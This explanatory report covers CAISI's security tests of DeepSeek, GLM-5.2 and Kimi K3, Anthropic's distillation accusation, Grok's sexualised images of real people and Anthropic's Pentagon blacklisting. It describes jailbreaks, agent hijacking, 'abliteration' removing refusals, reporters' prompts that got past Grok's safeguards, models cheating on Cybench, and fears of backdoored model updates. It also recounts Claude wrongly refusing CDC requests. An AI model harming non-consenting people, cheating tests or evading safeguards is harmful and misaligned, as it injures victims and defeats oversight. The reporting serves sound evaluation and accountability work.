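Hartford complained that CAISI had blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app and running its models independently. The app sends a user's data to servers in China. A downloaded model sends nothing to DeepSeek, and a model on an American hosting service sends data only to that service. Hartford is right that the privacy risk depends on which of these a person uses. But according to Ticong, CAISI's security results came from downloaded weights, so they apply wherever someone runs the same model without extra protection. They are weak evidence about the app, because DeepSeek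 may have added its own filters there. Hartford also stressed that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware in the weights, but CAISI didn't allege any in its release.

Hartford also objected that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral. He argued that including them would have shown readers that open models in general have fewer protections than closed ones. He overlooked gpt-oss, an open model that was in the comparison, though he mentioned elsewhere in the essay that it was very easy to jailbreak. CAISI's release gives a single figure of 8% for the American reference models, so readers can't tell how gpt-oss did.

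A related problem is that closed models usually come with protections outside the model itself. In a later evaluation of a Chinese model, NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI left on the American models' system-level safeguards for the security and safeguard tests. These included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. It tested the Chinese models without adding any safeguards. CAISI wanted to test each model as people would use it, which for an open model means running it themselves. That is the right comparison for a developer choosing between products as they come, but it can't show whether the American models would refuse more often than the Chinese ones if both ran without outside safeguards.

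CAISI says that some of the weaknesses apply to any open-weight model. Anyone who runs an open model can remove its tendency to refuse, for example by "abliteration", which alters the model itself. A determined criminal therefore doesn't need a jailbreak, and better jailbreak resistance would have made DeepSeek's models only slightly safer against such a person. Hijacking is different because the victim is the person running the model, who has good reason to keep its defences. The hijacking results are therefore the more useful warning about an open model. Developers can also strengthen open models. Ticong mentions that Huawei and Zhejiang University modified R1, and that Huawei says their version blocks nearly all common threats.

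Hartford also objected to private benchmarks because nobody can repeat them, but developers can't have trained their models on the answers. Public benchmarks can be repeated, though developers may have trained on them. The finding is therefore more credible where both kinds agree, as they do on programming and hacking, where DeepSeek's models were also behind on public tests.

Other testers also found DeepSeek weak at blocking harmful requests. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a test by the technology company Cisco in which DeepSeek blocked none of the harmful prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86% and Google's Gemini blocked 64%. Cisco used its own prompts and different American models, so its percentages aren't comparable with CAISI's. Gemini's result suggests that American models vary more than CAISI's single figure implies.

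CAISI has also published findings unfavorable to American companies. In an analysis of cheating on Cybench, NIST reported that GPT-5 found a solution online instead of solving the puzzle in three cases, and that OpenAI's o3 did so in one. It found no such cases for DeepSeek's R1 or R1-0528. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the three cases could have raised GPT-5's score by at most 7.5 percentage points, far less than its lead of about 34 points over DeepSeek's V3.1.

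### Later Chinese models and the size of the lag

CAISI's later results differed in part from those of 2025. In May 2026 it reversed its finding on cost. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI also found that censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, depended heavily on language. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

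The change was greatest on hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and none succeeded. The model also resisted attacks that CAISI's software designed for it longer than other open models did, though not as long as closed American models. DeepSeek's weakness in 2025 was therefore not inevitable for a Chinese or open model.

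GLM-5.2 did less well on other safeguards. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but refused none of ten CAISI tasks that involved writing working attacks without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. NIST (2026) released this mixed assessment on 17 July, after CAISI had reportedly been ordered to stop publishing. The inclusion of the hijacking result suggests that CAISI was not simply trying to discredit Chinese products. CAISI also used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended for mathematics problems, and without it GLM-5.2's scores would have been 5 to 10% lower.

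Such evaluations also produce the estimates of how far Chinese open models lag behind the American frontier. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI chooses the values that best fit all the results, then looks for the American model with a similar ability and compares release dates.

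CAISI estimated V4 Pro's ability at 800, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. On its scale, a 200-point lead multiplies the odds of success by about three. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

The table below compares CAISI's estimates with others. The figures for GLM-5.2 measure the time between its release and the release of the American model CAISI found most similar, which was GPT-5.2 overall and Opus 4.6 in hacking.

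| Chinese model | Source of the estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | General ability | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General ability | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General ability | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber skills | About 4 months |

All the estimates put the Chinese models three to eight months behind. CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro is the longest, which fits the suspicion that it favours American companies, but its estimates for GLM-5.2 are shorter, and UK AISI's range nearly reaches eight months. The lag may have shrunk between April and June 2026, or CAISI's estimates may differ because it used somewhat different benchmarks. Developers' own claims tend to be more favourable. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but the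 model scored 42% on CAISI's private PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6 at 60%.

A lag measured in months can also hide a wide gap in the most dangerous skills. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next major model, on the simulated 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test on 41 software flaws, the most serious outcome was running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best models did it for 20 flaws on average.

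Both results matter for policy. An open-weight model could now occasionally complete an attack that only a few closed models had managed, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. But the test had the same limits as it did for Mythos Preview. UK AISI's participation makes the findings harder to dismiss as American industrial policy, though a separate test would be stronger confirmation.

### The accusation of copying

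Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model can save much of the cost of developing the same abilities independently.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an "industrial scale". It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

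The number of exchanges doesn't show how useful they were. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a lab can use such grades as the reward signal when it trains a model by trial and error. It says DeepSeek also had Claude write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers and rewrite politically sensitive questions in forms that would satisfy censors. The rewritten questions were probably meant for training DeepSeek's models to steer away from such topics. If that is correct, an American model helped produce the kind of censorship CAISI had measured.

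These are claims about conduct, and the evidence for them differs in kind from CAISI's. Because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, anyone can repeat the public benchmarks and try known jailbreaks. Researchers can also build hijacking tests with AgentDojo, an open-source framework that NIST says CAISI used in earlier experiments. The private benchmarks are the only ones they can't repeat. Anthropic's case against the three labs, by contrast, depends on its own customer records.

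Anthropic said it had identified each lab "with high confidence" from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also said MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details are specific enough for someone with the records to confirm or refute them. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available", but it only described the evidence. It released no addresses, account data or request logs, and its one example of a suspicious prompt only approximates the real ones.

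As with the espionage campaign, publishing all the evidence could have helped others avoid detection. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities, any of which could support its account. Their confirmation would be particularly useful on attribution, because the accused labs used resellers that, by Anthropic's description, mixed their traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic's totals depend on how well it separated the two.

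Whether the alleged copying happened and whether it was wrong are separate questions. Fortune (2026) questioned where "industry standard practice begins" and wrote that Anthropic had accused the labs of violating "corporate law". Anthropic's post made the narrower allegation that they had violated its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a company may stay quiet on legal advice or because it sees no benefit in replying. DeepSeek had previously addressed a similar suspicion about OpenAI's models. In a disclosure quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, it said that web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have learned from them indirectly. It denied intentionally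 including such material in one late phase of its initial training, but the denial doesn't cover other phases or concern Claude. Outside investigators can't treat a resemblance between two models as proof of deliberate copying when both may have learned from the same web pages.

### Why Anthropic called copying a safety problem

Anthropic had a commercial reason to object to competitors copying its product, but it also made a safety argument. It wrote that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities could spread to armies, intelligence services and, if the developer publishes the weights, everyone else. This is plausible because a lab that collects millions of Claude's answers about programming gets its programming skill but few examples of it refusing to help with a weapon. The lab also doesn't get the classifiers that run outside the model.

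Outsiders can test the resulting models' safeguards, and so far they have often found them weak. Kimi K3, from a company Anthropic had accused of copying, didn't refuse to develop attacks, but neither did GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, which was not among the accused. A lack of investment in safeguards could explain both results, with or without copying. To show that copying itself weakens protections, a researcher would have to train two otherwise similar models, one with Claude's answers and one without, and compare their refusals.

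The accusation also supported Anthropic's position on export controls on advanced chips. Critics cite the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that the controls don't work. Anthropic replied that this progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that copying on such a scale required advanced chips. If so, the controls are more effective than they look. But the argument depends on how good the Chinese models would have been without Claude's answers, and Anthropic gave no estimate of that. The measured lag of three to eight months can't be used to estimate it, because it measures the models' capabilities regardless of how their developers achieved them.

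## Grok's sexualised images: regulators against xAI

A dispute began in January 2026 after Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, altered photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Grok's account posted the results on X, the social network that xAI also owns. Over the next two weeks the companies announced a series of fixes. Anyone with an internet connection could check xAI's claims, unlike those in the dispute over copying, and journalists and researchers tested the fixes, often within days.

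Complaints began after Grok gained a button for editing any image on X shortly before Christmas 2025, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found in *Grok Unleashed Updated* that users could get sexualised images with simple requests, without a jailbreak.

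### How many images there were

New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's account had posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Their data came from a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

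The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised. Applying that share to a total of 4.6 million images gives about 3 million sexualised images. This estimate is higher partly because CCDH included images of men and children.

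CCDH also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which it extrapolated to about 23,000. If the sample was random and the classification correct, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, overstates this as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. The true number could be lower than this central estimate, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition because CCDH counted swimwear as sexualised.

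CCDH was hardly neutral, since Musk had sued it in 2023 over an earlier study of X. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the group did not examine the original photos or establish who had consented, so some of the 3 million pictures may show adults who wanted them. But the newspaper's separate, lower estimate was still nearly two million images in nine days.

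### What the company announced and what testers found

The companies' claims about safeguards covered different products. People can use Grok through its public account on X, or privately through its own app and website.

| Date in 2026 | Announcement | Where it applied | What outsiders found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | "Lapses in safeguards" were being fixed | Not stated | Sexualised images continued in large numbers |
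| 8 January | Only paying subscribers could generate images | Grok's account on X | Fewer images, but subscribers could still undress women in pictures |
| 14 January | Nobody could put real people in revealing clothing | Grok's account on X | Far fewer such images on X, while the app and website still produced them |
| 14 January | A block on such images where they are illegal | Places the company did not name | Reporters in the US and UK still obtained sexualised images from the chatbot |

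*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the first statement appeared on Grok's own account. That account publishes the chatbot's automatic replies, so it is unclear whether anyone at xAI had approved the wording. The statement described the sexualised outputs as isolated cases (Lhomedet, 2026), but the image counts contradict that.

AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the account's images before X restricted image generation to subscribers, and virtually all of them afterwards. It concluded that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". In X's defence, paying customers are easier to identify, which helps if the company means to punish those who break the law, but identifying them does not undo the harm to women whose pictures they have already altered.

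The rule of 14 January worked better on X itself. AI Forensics found that people in minimal attire appeared in about half of the account's images around the New Year and in less than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of that drop must have come before the announcement could take effect, so the paywall or an earlier, unannounced filter probably caused some of it. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

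In *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, Desmarais (2026) reports that AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations from Grok's app and website on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. The finding doesn't show how many involved real people who had not consented. When Desmarais's own outlet, Euronews, requested a sexual image the next day, Grok refused and described new blocks on pictures of real people. One refusal and a chatbot's description of its own safeguards are weak evidence that those blocks were in place.

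Reuters ran a more systematic test, which it described in Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the US and UK gave the chatbot fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, and claimed that the people shown had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

- From 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, or 82%.
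- On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43, or 67%.

With so few prompts, the fall could be due to chance. In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the picture would be used to degrade someone. Grok often complied despite such warnings, but these counts leave out the failed requests, so they can't show whether the warnings made Grok less likely to comply. The reporters didn't request full nudity or sex acts, so the test didn't measure Grok's protections against those.

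Reuters also gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Plain requests that said the subject had not consented succeeded only with Grok, which weakens the defence that any image generator would have done the same. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* makes a version of that defence, noting that people can also misuse Google's and OpenAI's image tools, which may be true of people who work at it.

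X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". WIRED's *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* reports that an X spokesperson had told the magazine they understood the block on illegal images to cover the app and website too. At least one of the reporters who got images was in London. X could argue that those images were legal there, but it had not said which countries or images the block covered, so it is hard to hold the company to its claim.

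### What the regulators did

Asian governments acted first. India's IT ministry sent X a notice on 2 January ordering it to remove obscene images and report within 72 hours, according to The Standard's *Elon Musks Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes*. By 8 January officials were reportedly not fully satisfied with X's reply and likely to want details of each corrective step. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, citing its anti-pornography laws, and Malaysia blocked it a day later. Malaysia's regulator also announced legal action against X and xAI for failing to protect users. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards, and Indonesia followed on 1 February.

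California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January, at the urging of Governor Gavin Newsom. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued the company in California over sexual images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. On 14 October it announced that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had met its duties on illegal content. If it believes X failed, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision.

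Ofcom obtained changes without a ruling. It found that people could view pornography on X from some accounts without proving their age, and X fixed this. Ofcom could not investigate image creation in Grok's app and website because of gaps in the Act's coverage of chatbots, but SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) agreed to block pornographic image generation there for people in the UK.

Ofcom also wrote that the company had restricted the app and website in January to prevent images of real people in revealing clothing, but it did not say that the restrictions worked. Its account is hard to reconcile with Reuters' results of 27 and 28 January. Either the restrictions came later that month or they let many requests through.

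The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. The Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its annual revenue. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X or a system related to it. The Commission had not ruled by 3 December.

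By then the EU had banned AI systems that make sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting users from such tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new prohibition when it had not yet enforced its existing rules.

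Canada's privacy commissioner reached a finding sooner, concluding in June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. The commissioner had extended an existing investigation of X to xAI in January.

### The charge of censorship

On 9 January the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he wanted to consider all options, including a ban on X. Musk replied that the government wanted "any excuse for censorship" and called it "fascist". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of Congress, called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X. Vergnolle describes the US administration putting intense pressure on European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly.

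Musk had some grounds for suspicion, because several politicians and officials had announced their conclusions before anyone had investigated. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who called the images "illegal" on 5 January, three weeks before the investigation opened. Newsom, a Democrat, accused xAI of choosing to host "a breeding ground for predators". A ban on X would also have cut off millions of people who had never asked Grok to alter a photo.

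The rules are a better test of the charge than the politicians' language. The British and European cases concern intimate images of people who did not consent, sexual images of children, and whether X assessed and dealt with the risk, none of which depends on anyone's political opinion. Satire is a possible exception, since politicians appear in about 2% of the images analysed in AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). But X's own rule of 14 January bars revealing pictures of any real person, with no exception for satire or even for people who consent.

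Ofcom doesn't seem to have been looking for a pretext either. It admitted that the law gave it no power over images made in Grok's app, and it dropped age checks from its investigation once X had made changes. In the autumn it also opened investigations into Meta and the owner of Pornhub. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator with no obvious reason to help a British government censor X, called Grok's output "unacceptable" and a clear violation of the American law against such images that he had sponsored.

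Musk's argument is stronger against other rules. Malaysia's law bans "grossly offensive" and "indecent" content, which could include a good deal of legitimate speech. Ofcom is also pressing X to remove more illegal hate and terror content, where crime is harder to distinguish from opinion than it is with photographs altered to undress strangers.

### Why reporters could test this claim

Nine reporters were able to show with 98 prompts that Grok's safeguards were failing, because the pictures were themselves the harm and anyone could recognise it. A tester who gets a model to write attack code still has to find out whether the code works against a defended network. With biological weapons, a tester would need expert knowledge to judge the model's instructions and could not safely carry them out. It also matters less here whether the model gives people an ability they lacked before (known as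 uplift), because a woman whose undressed picture appears under her own post is harmed just as much if another program could have made it.

Some of Grok's safeguards were still hard to check. Reporters can't lawfully try to generate sexual images of children, so evidence about the safeguards against them had to come from images other users had already made. Researchers also depended on access to X, and Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform blocked his organisation's work on non-consensual sexual images.

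The claims about conduct again depend on internal records. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, but they don't establish what those people told their managers. The relevant records may be among those the Commission has ordered X to preserve until the end of 2026.

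## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, complained that Anthropic's limits on Claude were too strict, the opposite of governments' complaint in the Grok case. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and in early March the government designated the company a supply-chain risk.

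The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether current models are reliable enough to kill without human supervision, whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation, and who decides which lawful uses the military may make of a product it buys. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's lawsuits, especially Judge Rita Lin's account of the record in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

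### How the talks failed

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always excluded the two disputed uses.

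In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an internal Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little room for an exception.

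Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording in courteous e-mails from December to early March. The two sides were blunter in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

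At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

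The next afternoon President Trump ordered "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The formal paperwork is dated 3 March. As of September, Anthropic was the only American company to have received the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

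### Is Claude reliable enough for autonomous weapons?

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Language models sometimes depart from their developers' goals, which is more dangerous when they act with little supervision. Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not on doubts about the Pentagon's military expertise.

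Anthropic's capability claim is unusual because the company was telling a paying customer that its product wasn't good enough. Making the claim put a large contract at risk, which suggests that Anthropic meant it, although a company can also win goodwill from other customers and its staff by refusing military work. Anthropic said it relied on training and testing, but Lin's account of the evidence includes no error rates and no comparison with human soldiers or existing weapons. Settling the matter would require testing a complete weapon system, including its sensors and rules for opening fire, under combat-like conditions.

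Anthropic objected to mass surveillance only partly because of reliability. It warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a failure that testers could measure. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a problem that a more accurate model would make worse.

The Pentagon answered that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools, according to Lin's summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. There is a good case for this. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, with prompts that imitate the intended work, and it knows far more than Anthropic about weapons and the situations in which soldiers use them. A contractual ban would also stay in force after a better model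 arrived, unless the supplier agreed to lift it.

One argument the government's lawyers made also helps Anthropic. At a hearing on 30 July, they described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. Two appeals judges had said something similar in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Gregory Katsas's worry that "the model is still unpredictable" and Neomi Rao's description of it as "a fundamental black box". If the buyer can't predict what a model will do, it has reason to distrust the supplier, but also reason not to let the model choose targets. No court tested or ruled on Claude's reliability.

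### Could Anthropic alter or disable Claude?

Michael set out the government's case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum he wrote on 2 March. He warned that the company could "disable" Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also warned that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", perhaps with hidden biases or backdoors.

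In court declarations, Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector said that the company hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and then cannot see what users type, change the model or switch it off. To alter Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone installs it. The government version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

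The Pentagon did not contradict this description, though it was well placed to do so because the models run on its own systems. On 17 March Michael still told the court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers had written that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Lin concluded that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" such access. She relied on detailed evidence from Anthropic that the government had left unanswered, and did not inspect the software herself. That evidence deserves more trust than a company's usual assurances because the government had the means and motive to expose an error.

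The government's fallback argument was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. This is harder to rule out, since testers can miss a behaviour that appears only in a situation they never tried. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests models on the scenarios it plans to use them for, decides when to install them, and had not claimed to find any wrongdoing in its audit of Anthropic's existing technology. Many defence software suppliers could hide something in an update. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its argument depended on whether it could trust the company.

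It offered two incidents as grounds for distrust. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop it, although a commander might well find the executive's question unsettling while troops are in action.

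### Who sets limits on lawful military use?

Hegseth's position on authority doesn't depend on any threat of sabotage. Elected officials answer to the public for military decisions, while Congress and the courts determine what is lawful. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part in the decision without answering to anyone. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected to the "operational uncertainty" when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on. As an example, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer with minutes to act would still see it as asking a company for permission.

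Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but argued that a company can decide what it is willing to sell. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. This weakens Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted a "veto power" over military operations, since the company could withhold Claude but could not stop the Pentagon from using a competitor's model for the same job. The offer helped less while good substitutes were scarce. In March the Washington Post, quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, described Claude as "deeply embedded in the military's systems" and in use for the bombing campaign in Iran.

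Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and claimed limits comparable to Anthropic's. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published in early March. He dismissed much of what the two said about it as "just straight up lies". Amodei probably believed this, since he was writing for his staff and not for the public. But he was writing about a competitor that had just gained from his company's exclusion, and his belief isn't evidence about OpenAI's contract.

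Another supplier's limits are comparable to Anthropic's only if they forbid some uses that the law allows. Anthropic's policy prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" even where they were legal. The Pentagon's standard clause, which Hegseth had ordered into every AI contract, permits any lawful use. A supplier that accepts the clause can add a promise that the military will obey the law on surveillance and weapons, but that promise forbids nothing the clause allows. The supplier can also build filters into its product. These could enforce limits better than Anthropic's policy did, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. How much protection a filter provides depends on what it blocks and who can order its removal.

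OpenAI gained commercially from the dispute. In June, Michael said the Pentagon was about two-thirds through its move away from Anthropic, and MeriTalk reports that the replacements included OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a brief in the California case in a personal capacity, and a brief by 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's risks.

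### What the designation does

The government made two designations on the same day, under laws with similar wording. Congress passed the older law, Section 3252, out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code in military systems. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the expected culprits as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

| | Section 3252 (Title 10) | Section 4713 (Title 41) |
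|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | The same, plus extracting data, with "manipulate" in place of "subvert" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
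| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as intelligence networks and weapons. It does not let him restrict other agencies' purchases or a contractor's dealings with the supplier in unrelated work. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" therefore went well beyond this authority. The government later conceded that this part of his order had no basis in the statute, but never withdrew it.

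Before any court examined the order, it led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner to switch to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026, many times the value of the $200 million agreement. The government cited Anthropic's rapid growth in the spring as proof that the label had done little harm. But Lin had suspended the measures by then, so the growth doesn't show how much harm they would have done.

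The designation that survived is narrower than Hegseth's post. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a standard clause forbids contractors to use a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". It is unclear whether this covers a Claude-based accounting program that a contractor uses throughout its business. Contractors who must certify that they don't use Claude may find it easier to remove it everywhere, so Anthropic can lose customers outside defence even under the narrower ban.

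### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and to change suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and made the block permanent.

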